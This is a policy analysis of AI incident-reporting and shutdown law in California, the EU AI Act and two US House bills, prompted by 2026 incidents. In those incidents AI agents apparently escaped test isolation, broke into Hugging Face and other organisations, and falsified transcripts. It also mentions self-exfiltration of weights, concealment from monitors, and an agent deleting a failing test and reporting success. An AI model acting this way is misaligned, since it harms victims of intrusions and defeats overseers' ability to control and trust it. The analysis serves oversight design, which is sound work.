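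Under the proposal, developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Storage is probably cheap compared with training a model, but the records may contain customers' private conversations, and keeping them longer exposes those customers to leaks. A company can also preserve evidence only once it knows there has been an incident. Researchers linked OpenAI to the May attack on RubyGems only in September. A developer that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had its logs from May, so the law also needs a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs.

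Developers would file quarterly risk reports instead of the present summaries of internal use, and would update them within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level last reported. Cal OES could send confidential alerts to other exposed developers and share reports with federal agencies and other states under equivalent confidentiality. Companies may fear that rivals will learn about their weaknesses, and a leaked alert could teach attackers a new method. The office could limit both risks by describing the flaw without naming the company. The power to send alerts would be among the most useful amendments during an attack, because Cal OES could use one developer's report to warn the others.

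### California's proposed shutdown power

None of these amendments would let the state stop a model. California's legislature came closer in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year, an intermediate draft of SB 53 addressed shutdown only through disclosure. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the draft did not require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models.

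After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to prepare new safety measures. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasts the order with the veto two years earlier. *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, regular outside checks that the switch works, and a definition of critical safety incidents that covers the recent losses of control.

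The order bound the agencies and placed no new duty on developers. Its plan for checking kill switches also depends on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state will approve to assess AI systems. A law signed earlier that month created the scheme, but the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving these bodies. When they start work, they should test whether a developer can find every copy of a model as well as stop one, since OpenAI overlooked one version for several days in July.

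The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on 18 November. It recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI law and alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

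The governor's summary does not define an emergency, name the official who would give the order, or describe an appeal process. The definition is the most urgent of these. If legislators reused SB 53's current list of critical safety incidents, the state could not have ordered anything during the Hugging Face breach, but too loose a definition could let an official shut down a widely used model over a rumour. A workable definition might require evidence that a model is causing or about to cause serious harm and that the developer has not contained it.

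Choosing which official can order a suspension means weighing speed against knowledge. Cal OES is used to acting at night and on weekends but was not set up to judge AI models, while a specialist panel would understand the evidence better but take longer to assemble. One option is to let a named official order a suspension for a day or two and have a panel or court decide whether to extend it. The official should also be able to limit the order to a single account or test, because a California order to shut down a whole model would cut off users in every other state, including hospitals, even though those states' officials had no part in the decision.

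Even a well-written shutdown power would have done little in July without earlier reports. Cal OES had no reason to call OpenAI before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by then the break-in was over. If Cal OES had been notified of the captured server on 8 July, it could have questioned OpenAI's decision on 7 July to resume the tests, and suspended them if the answers were poor. For this kind of incident, the reporting changes are more useful than the shutdown power and much easier to draft.

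Newsom leaves the decision to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. Moses explains that an urgency clause can bring the date forward but needs a two-thirds vote. He expects some version of the shutdown power to pass, although AI companies tend to oppose letting governments switch off their models. Congress could also override the state's law.

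## The EU AI Act: incident reports and the Commission's powers

The European Union already combines a reporting duty with a power to restrict models, which California is still considering. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to report incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This was about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

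### A definition written for AI systems

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These providers are roughly the frontier developers covered by the American state laws. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

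*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) traces the problem with this definition to the act's history. Legislators first wrote the act for AI systems, meaning products that use a model for a particular purpose. They added rules for the models themselves after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but reused the definition of a serious incident without adapting it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the most detailed official reading of the definition. It covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and expressly leaves general-purpose models aside, so it can guide developers of those models only by analogy. Under the draft, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify, and one example is the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore. The hospital attack might therefore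 fall outside that heading if the hospital recovered its records from backups after a week of disruption. But the draft also counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health and accepts indirect causes, so the attack might qualify if a single patient's treatment went wrong because doctors could not open the records. That threshold is far lower than California's, which requires a catastrophic risk or harm.

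### Deadlines and contents of a report

The act's only deadline for developers is "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns this into fixed time limits.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
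| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. For the Hugging Face breach, the first report would have been due by 25 July if OpenAI's account of when it found the link is correct, or by 21 July if Reuters' sources are correct.

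The first report covers much more than California's form. It gives the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and the company's recommendations for authorities. These recommendations could be the most useful part in an emergency, because the developer may know which other organisations need a warning. A company that lacks some of this information still files the report and notes what is missing.

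Until an incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It also describes any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses, though a near miss alone does not require a report. The company keeps its documentation for at least five years.

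The Code also partly addresses the problem of companies that do not look for incidents. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents to them. These duties suit cases like RubyGems and the German wiki, where outsiders noticed first.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code is less clear about which incidents to report than about when to report them. Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission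 published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. But the template follows the Code's list of what a report must contain, so it does not settle which events qualify.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, according to Herbosch, but it is much less clear that the act required it to. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and Herbosch sees no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights, so the only remaining possible ground for a required report is serious harm to property.

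In the rules on AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The draft guidance fits this reading. Its test is whether the damage stops the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Hugging Face had to rebuild several machines, so a lawyer could argue that it temporarily lost the use of them. But the hardware was sound, and a court might well find the argument strained.

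The Commission could also rely on its guidelines on general-purpose models, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Herbosch finds this persuasive because reporting is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks, and the Code lists cyber offence among them. The EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording.

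The literal reading deserves more weight than Herbosch gives it. He acknowledges that neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. Under the Code's glossary, the act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a cyber breach that also causes one of the four harms in the act. A court may also hesitate to uphold a fine for failing to report an event that the legal definition leaves out. EU legislators amended other parts of the act in July 2026 without fixing the definition.

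Even under the Commission's guidelines, a breach "related to the model" might mean only an attack on the model, such as the theft of its weights. Herbosch points out that the guidelines' examples include self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, so the model can be the attacker. This reading is more convincing, because it would make little sense to require a report when a thief copies a model but not when the model breaks into another company's systems. The Code more clearly covers attacks by a model, because its test is whether the involvement of the company's model led to a breach.

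The breach must also be "serious", a term that neither the guidelines nor the Code defines. Herbosch relies on the agents' escape from isolation, their number and their falsified transcripts. These facts show how dangerous the models were more than how much harm Hugging Face suffered. It is reasonable for a regulator of models to focus on that danger, but this focus is hard to derive from a definition based on harm.

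The larger obstacle is that OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers also think the exemption puts testing outside the act. The exemption sensibly lets researchers try out a model without treating each experiment as a product, but legislators probably did not anticipate experiments in which a model breaks into other companies' systems.

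A purposive reading can avoid the exemption because the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The definition includes indirect causes, so Sol's part may be enough to bring the incident under the act. Herbosch argues that the report would then have to cover the research model too, since a report that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the relevant information. He also cites lawyers who believe that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. The Code's commitment to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" also supports this view.

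Internal deployment can also bring an unreleased model under the act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The act might therefore cover a frontier model that a company's engineers use every day to build its products, but it is much harder to apply to a model that is only being tested.

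OpenAI probably had to report the breach, but only because Sol took part. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, the agents could have done much the same damage, and the company would have had a good argument for not reporting it.

### What OpenAI reported, and proposals for clearer rules

OpenAI's other decisions are hard to reconcile with either reading. It filed a report on the German wiki, where its agents had made about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and no one has shown measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, where its agents reportedly tried to take access keys. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that no formal report was filed and said the AI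 Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Herbosch thinks legal uncertainty may explain part of this.

He wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by models count, and to cover near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. The Office could do this quickly, and most companies would probably follow, since the guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the act. But a company determined to resist could still rely on the wording of the definition, which only legislators can change.

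Near misses are the most valuable of these additions. If the reporting duty had clearly covered the server takeover of 5 July and the models involved, the AI Office would have received a report by the day before the break-in at Hugging Face, even under the Code's five-day deadline.

Herbosch would also extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally, when an incident has a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU. He is unsure that the current act supports this. An amendment would be safer, and reporting should depend on where the harm occurs, because a victim in Paris is harmed just as much if the attacker's model was never on sale there.

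Herbosch's remaining proposal is a safe harbour. At present, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing and does not in itself lead to a fine. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this principle with EU rules on personal data breaches but doubts whether it will hold in practice. The Commission can still penalise the failure that the report reveals. Herbosch describes a stronger version, modelled on aviation, that would protect the reporter from sanctions. He also describes a softer one, in which the AI Office would promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and to concentrate on monitoring them.

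The softer version needs no new law, but a company can't rely on it much, because officials would be under the most pressure to abandon it after a grave incident, when the company would have most to fear from reporting. Full immunity would be too generous, because a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly. A better rule would stop the Commission from using the report itself as evidence for a fine, but let it prove the underlying failure from other records. The rule should not protect companies that report late or leave things out.

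### Powers to question, examine and restrict

The Commission can act without waiting for an incident report. It can demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and request changes to the model or its withdrawal under Article 93.

When the Commission demands information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company but doesn't have to. The article sets no minimum deadline, so in principle the Commission could ask for an answer within hours. But it can ask only for what it needs to assess whether the company complies with the act, or for what its Scientific Panel of independent experts needs for its own work. In the hospital case, officials would want to know which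 other hospitals the agent had tried to enter. A cautious company could object that this has nothing to do with its own compliance, though officials could reply that they are checking how it tracks serious incidents.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when written information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation with a formal alert, which requires a simple majority of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

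The access power is broad. Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

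The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which prevents the company from learning how officials test its model and preparing for the next round. But an intruder who stole an evaluator's credentials would then leave fewer traces, so outside experts must follow security protocols. The Commission must also consider their ties with the company over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation focuses on access to the model, but according to Fortune, the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. Interviews could help settle the dispute over when OpenAI's managers knew.

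Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fines described earlier make such a "request" close to an emergency order in practice. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission could arguably request withdrawal without an evaluation, because that clause requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider can also offer its own remedies during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

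The implementing regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. This condition is a serious weakness in an emergency, because the company best placed to stop an attack may have broken no rule. The hospital's attacker, for example, might be a customer who got past the developer's reasonable safeguards. Articles 91 to 93 also do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators never granted.

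It is also uncertain whether the Commission could stop a test. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern the model's availability on the market, and OpenAI's research model had never been on the market. Interim measures are not limited to market availability, but the Commission would first have to show that the act applied to the model.

The Commission follows a slower procedure for fines. It opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply, and gives the company access to the documents behind the findings. These safeguards are proper for a penalty that could reach hundreds of millions of euros, but the regulation does not require them before an interim measure.

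### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had sent selected developers information requests on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

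In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is good evidence that authorities should have the power to demand information, since two companies that were willing to cooperate still did not supply what officials thought they needed.

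Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation of models, and how companies monitor the use of their models, which are the right subjects for preventing another breach. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers lost control of models. By early December the Commission had apparently announced no fine, restriction or compulsory evaluation of a model, so its powers of access and withdrawal remain largely untested.

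The AI Office has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Fortune reported that the Commission was adding 38. A team of that size can question several companies over a few months, but it would struggle to examine a model's weights while handling a live attack.

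### Whether the powers are fast enough

The legal text would allow the Commission to act quickly in some cases. Suppose the July breach happened again and the victim called the AI Office on the first day without knowing whose agents were responsible. The office could ask every major developer whether any of its agents were communicating with the servers involved, and set a deadline of one day. It could do this without an evaluation or a finding of wrongdoing, and the question would fit each developer's duty to keep track of serious incidents.

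An order to stop would be slower. The Commission would have to identify the model, decide whether the act covers it, and either justify a withdrawal as necessary or find an apparent infringement. Officials might do this in a few days if they had prepared the documents beforehand, but that is too slow if an agent is locking hospital records overnight. Articles 55 and 91 to 93 do not expressly require a company to have a contact on duty at all hours or a tested shutdown capability, and they do not require the AI Office to have someone reachable at all hours. The Office could fix much of this without legislation by agreeing on emergency contacts with the major developers, drafting standard requests in advance and running a joint drill.

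### High-risk systems and foreign regulators

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include software used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into regulated products. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two for widespread infringements or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. California's law sets no such deadline for its officials.

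Article 73 also includes a protection for evidence that the Code's reporting rules lack. A provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates and edits to log files as examples of such changes. Developers of general-purpose models should have a similar duty, with an exception for changes needed to stop an attack.

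The duty formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, but it will have little effect for some time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Some providers will then report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A hospital or power company that suffers an attack may also have to report it under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services.

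Reports to European authorities could help officials elsewhere. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Herbosch mentions American regulators as possible recipients. After the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had a report that California's emergency office did not think California law required. The Commission and its American counterparts would need to conclude an arrangement before an attack, because one negotiated after it began would come too late.

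## Bills in Congress that would let officials order a model shut down

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would give federal officials a shutdown power like the one California is considering. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act after certain incidents, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model based on a prediction of mass harm.

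### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) quotes Lieu as wanting the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. A system counts if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because those prices tend to fall, the law could stop covering a model that is no less dangerous than before, but Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this. The bill also covers large businesses that run systems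 built on someone else's model, which is sensible because the program that drives an agent often runs on the deploying business's machines. The bill would not cover a company that has trained a very capable model but sells nothing.

Covered companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, shut the whole system down, or take steps in between. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 90 days of the bill becoming law. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build the shutdown capability before the standards are published. The bill doesn't require companies to test this capability or run drills, which is a serious omission given that OpenAI overlooked one version of its model for several days in July.

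When it writes the rules, the department must consider a graduated approach, with milder measures for smaller risks. A company might first slow the model down, limit who can use it or reduce its computing power. It could then disable one capability, such as running commands on other computers, before suspending the model or shutting it down. It could also move customers who depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This would matter to a hospital that uses the same model that an attacker is using against it. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it only has to consider these things, so it could write a rule without any of the milder steps.

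### When Homeland Security could issue an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
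- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Only the second kind requires anyone to be hurt. The third and fourth are broad enough to include fairly ordinary misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success has arguably concealed an action from a monitor and pursued a goal nobody gave it. An official could not reasonably shut down a model over that, because an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But proportionality is the main legal limit on the order. An official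 can issue one even if the developer has contained the incident and the danger has passed, and the order has no expiry date.

The bill is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover the incident that prompted it. Homeland Security could reply that a break-in at another company is not part of any test. The bill slightly supports this reply by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors should limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

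Another difficulty is that officials' power to stop the agent in the hospital attack would depend on why it attacked. If hostile instructions in an email had hijacked the agent, or it had misunderstood a harmless job, it would be pursuing an unintended goal in critical infrastructure, and officials could act at once. If a customer had told it to attack, it would be doing what its operator wanted, and officials might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The power to stop the agent should not depend on the cause, because nobody knows the cause at two in the morning.

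Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That is too slow for an emergency power, and no faster than California's usual deadline, which would have given no useful warning in July.

### Carrying out and challenging the order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the data a system automatically records about its own operation. This duty starts only with the order, so it would not save logs the company had already deleted. The company must also tell users how the order affects them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and could also subpoena documents and testimony. These checks are useful because a company can mistakenly believe it has stopped every copy of a model.

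A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but has to obey the order in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is treated as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This lets the company get to court quickly, but the bill doesn't require written reasons for the order the judges would be reviewing. The Secretary does have to explain the decision in a report to Congress, and should send the company the same explanation.

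Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, a $20 million fine is about 15 times its average daily revenue from covered systems. A company with much larger sales might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to comply, though the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

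Another clause could undermine these penalties. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the law would treat the violation as if it had never happened. That is fair for a late form or a broken reporting portal, but the clause should not apply to emergency orders. A shutdown switch that fails during an attack is also a technical defect, and a company that repaired it four weeks later could argue that it owed no penalty.

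### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the group that introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Obernolte revised it in November. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of its language from California's SB 53 but changes parts that matter for emergencies.

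Any company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The bill lists the same four kinds of incident as California, but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify. The server takeover of 5 July probably would too, although the bill does not define loss of control and a company could claim that it had regained control quickly. Commerce should define the term, because otherwise each company will decide for itself what counts as loss of control.

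The July text has no separate clause on near misses, but it covers many of them because an escape that harms nobody is still a loss of control. It would not cover a failed attempt to steal weights, or an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment.

A developer would have 72 hours to report, counted from the same point as in Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Ordinary reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this officer, who would also license the independent organisations that assess the largest developers.

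The required report needs as little detail as California's, though the Under Secretary may ask for more by regulation. The bill gives officials no general power to subpoena records or testimony about an incident. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new independent assessment of a very large developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Probably only a handful of companies qualify. With a smaller developer, officials would mostly have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

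Developers above a lower threshold, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to register three contact people with Commerce. Registering contacts takes little effort and is useful preparation for an emergency. None of the three would have to answer the phone at night, but a regulation could easily add that requirement.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and so could not extend the bill to efficiently trained models that fall below it. California's law has the same gap. The ban on lowering the threshold was presumably meant to protect small companies from an expanding regulator, but allowing a lower threshold only for companies that spend heavily on AI would protect them equally well.

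### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

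The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could therefore say that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon presents such a risk every day it is on sale. The developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might well agree, but the developer could not take that argument to court straight away.

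The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, so the Secretary could suspend a model within hours.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company can apply for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the government has to show its evidence and prove that the evidence is adequate, although the hearing officer works for the Secretary. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that includes the facts and main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires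 a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Ordinary court review begins only after a final order. Until then, a court can hear constitutional claims but cannot decide whether the Secretary misread the statute or the evidence. If a provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, the company might never get ordinary review, even if its model had been off the market for six weeks. Courts should not hold up an order on the first night of an attack, but a judge could safely review it within a week or so. The bill does limit one obvious abuse by barring the Secretary from repeatedly issuing provisional orders on the same facts.

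The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violates one, or directs someone else to, could also face up to ten years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously than a fine on the company.

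The order can be much narrower than a ban. It can cover one group of users, one purpose or one means of access, and it can let the model run again once specified safeguards are in place. It must state the conditions for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. These provisions are close to what Perez recommends for stop orders, and they are better than anything in the Kill Switch Act.

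Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. OpenAI therefore could not have justified leaving one version running in July. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which could include a cloud provider. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who runs a downloaded copy.

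The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary a detailed power to suspend a model but does not require the developer to keep the technical ability to obey, or to preserve its logs when an order arrives. The Kill Switch Act imposes both duties, but its procedure is much weaker. The two bills would fit together quite well if Congress removed a conflict between them. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If both bills passed as written, Homeland Security might be able to stop a model for deceiving a monitor but not for threatening a catastrophe.

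The Secretary also might not hear about a danger in time. The organisation assessing a very large developer must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk that the developer has not adequately reduced. Incident reports from all other developers go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but has no express duty to pass on an urgent one, though a single sentence could add that duty.

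### Federal law in place of state reports

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws on consumer protection, crime and privacy, and could regulate the businesses that use AI. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, defends this approach in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that contrasts "clear, uniform" standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

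A single federal standard is easier for developers to follow, and a 72-hour report covering incidents without injuries would be better than California's present rule. Under the bill, however, Cal OES, California's emergency office, would no longer be entitled to a report. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but a state's emergency staff would then depend on the attorney general's office to forward them during an attack. The bill should let each state name its emergency office as a recipient too.

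The bill would also leave a gap in reporting at the start. The July text sets no delay for overriding state law, but it would give Commerce 180 days to build the system through which developers report. In the meantime, developers might owe incident reports to neither the states nor the federal government, apart from the 24-hour notice to law enforcement. A state might argue that its existing law survives because the bill refers to "new" obligations, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones. The simplest solution would be to keep state duties in force until the federal system opens.

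California's proposed shutdown power might survive, because shutdown orders are not among the three subjects. Its plan for outside organisations to check each company's kill switch would be more vulnerable, because it resembles an outside audit. California could then order a company to shut down a model but have trouble finding out beforehand whether the company could do so.

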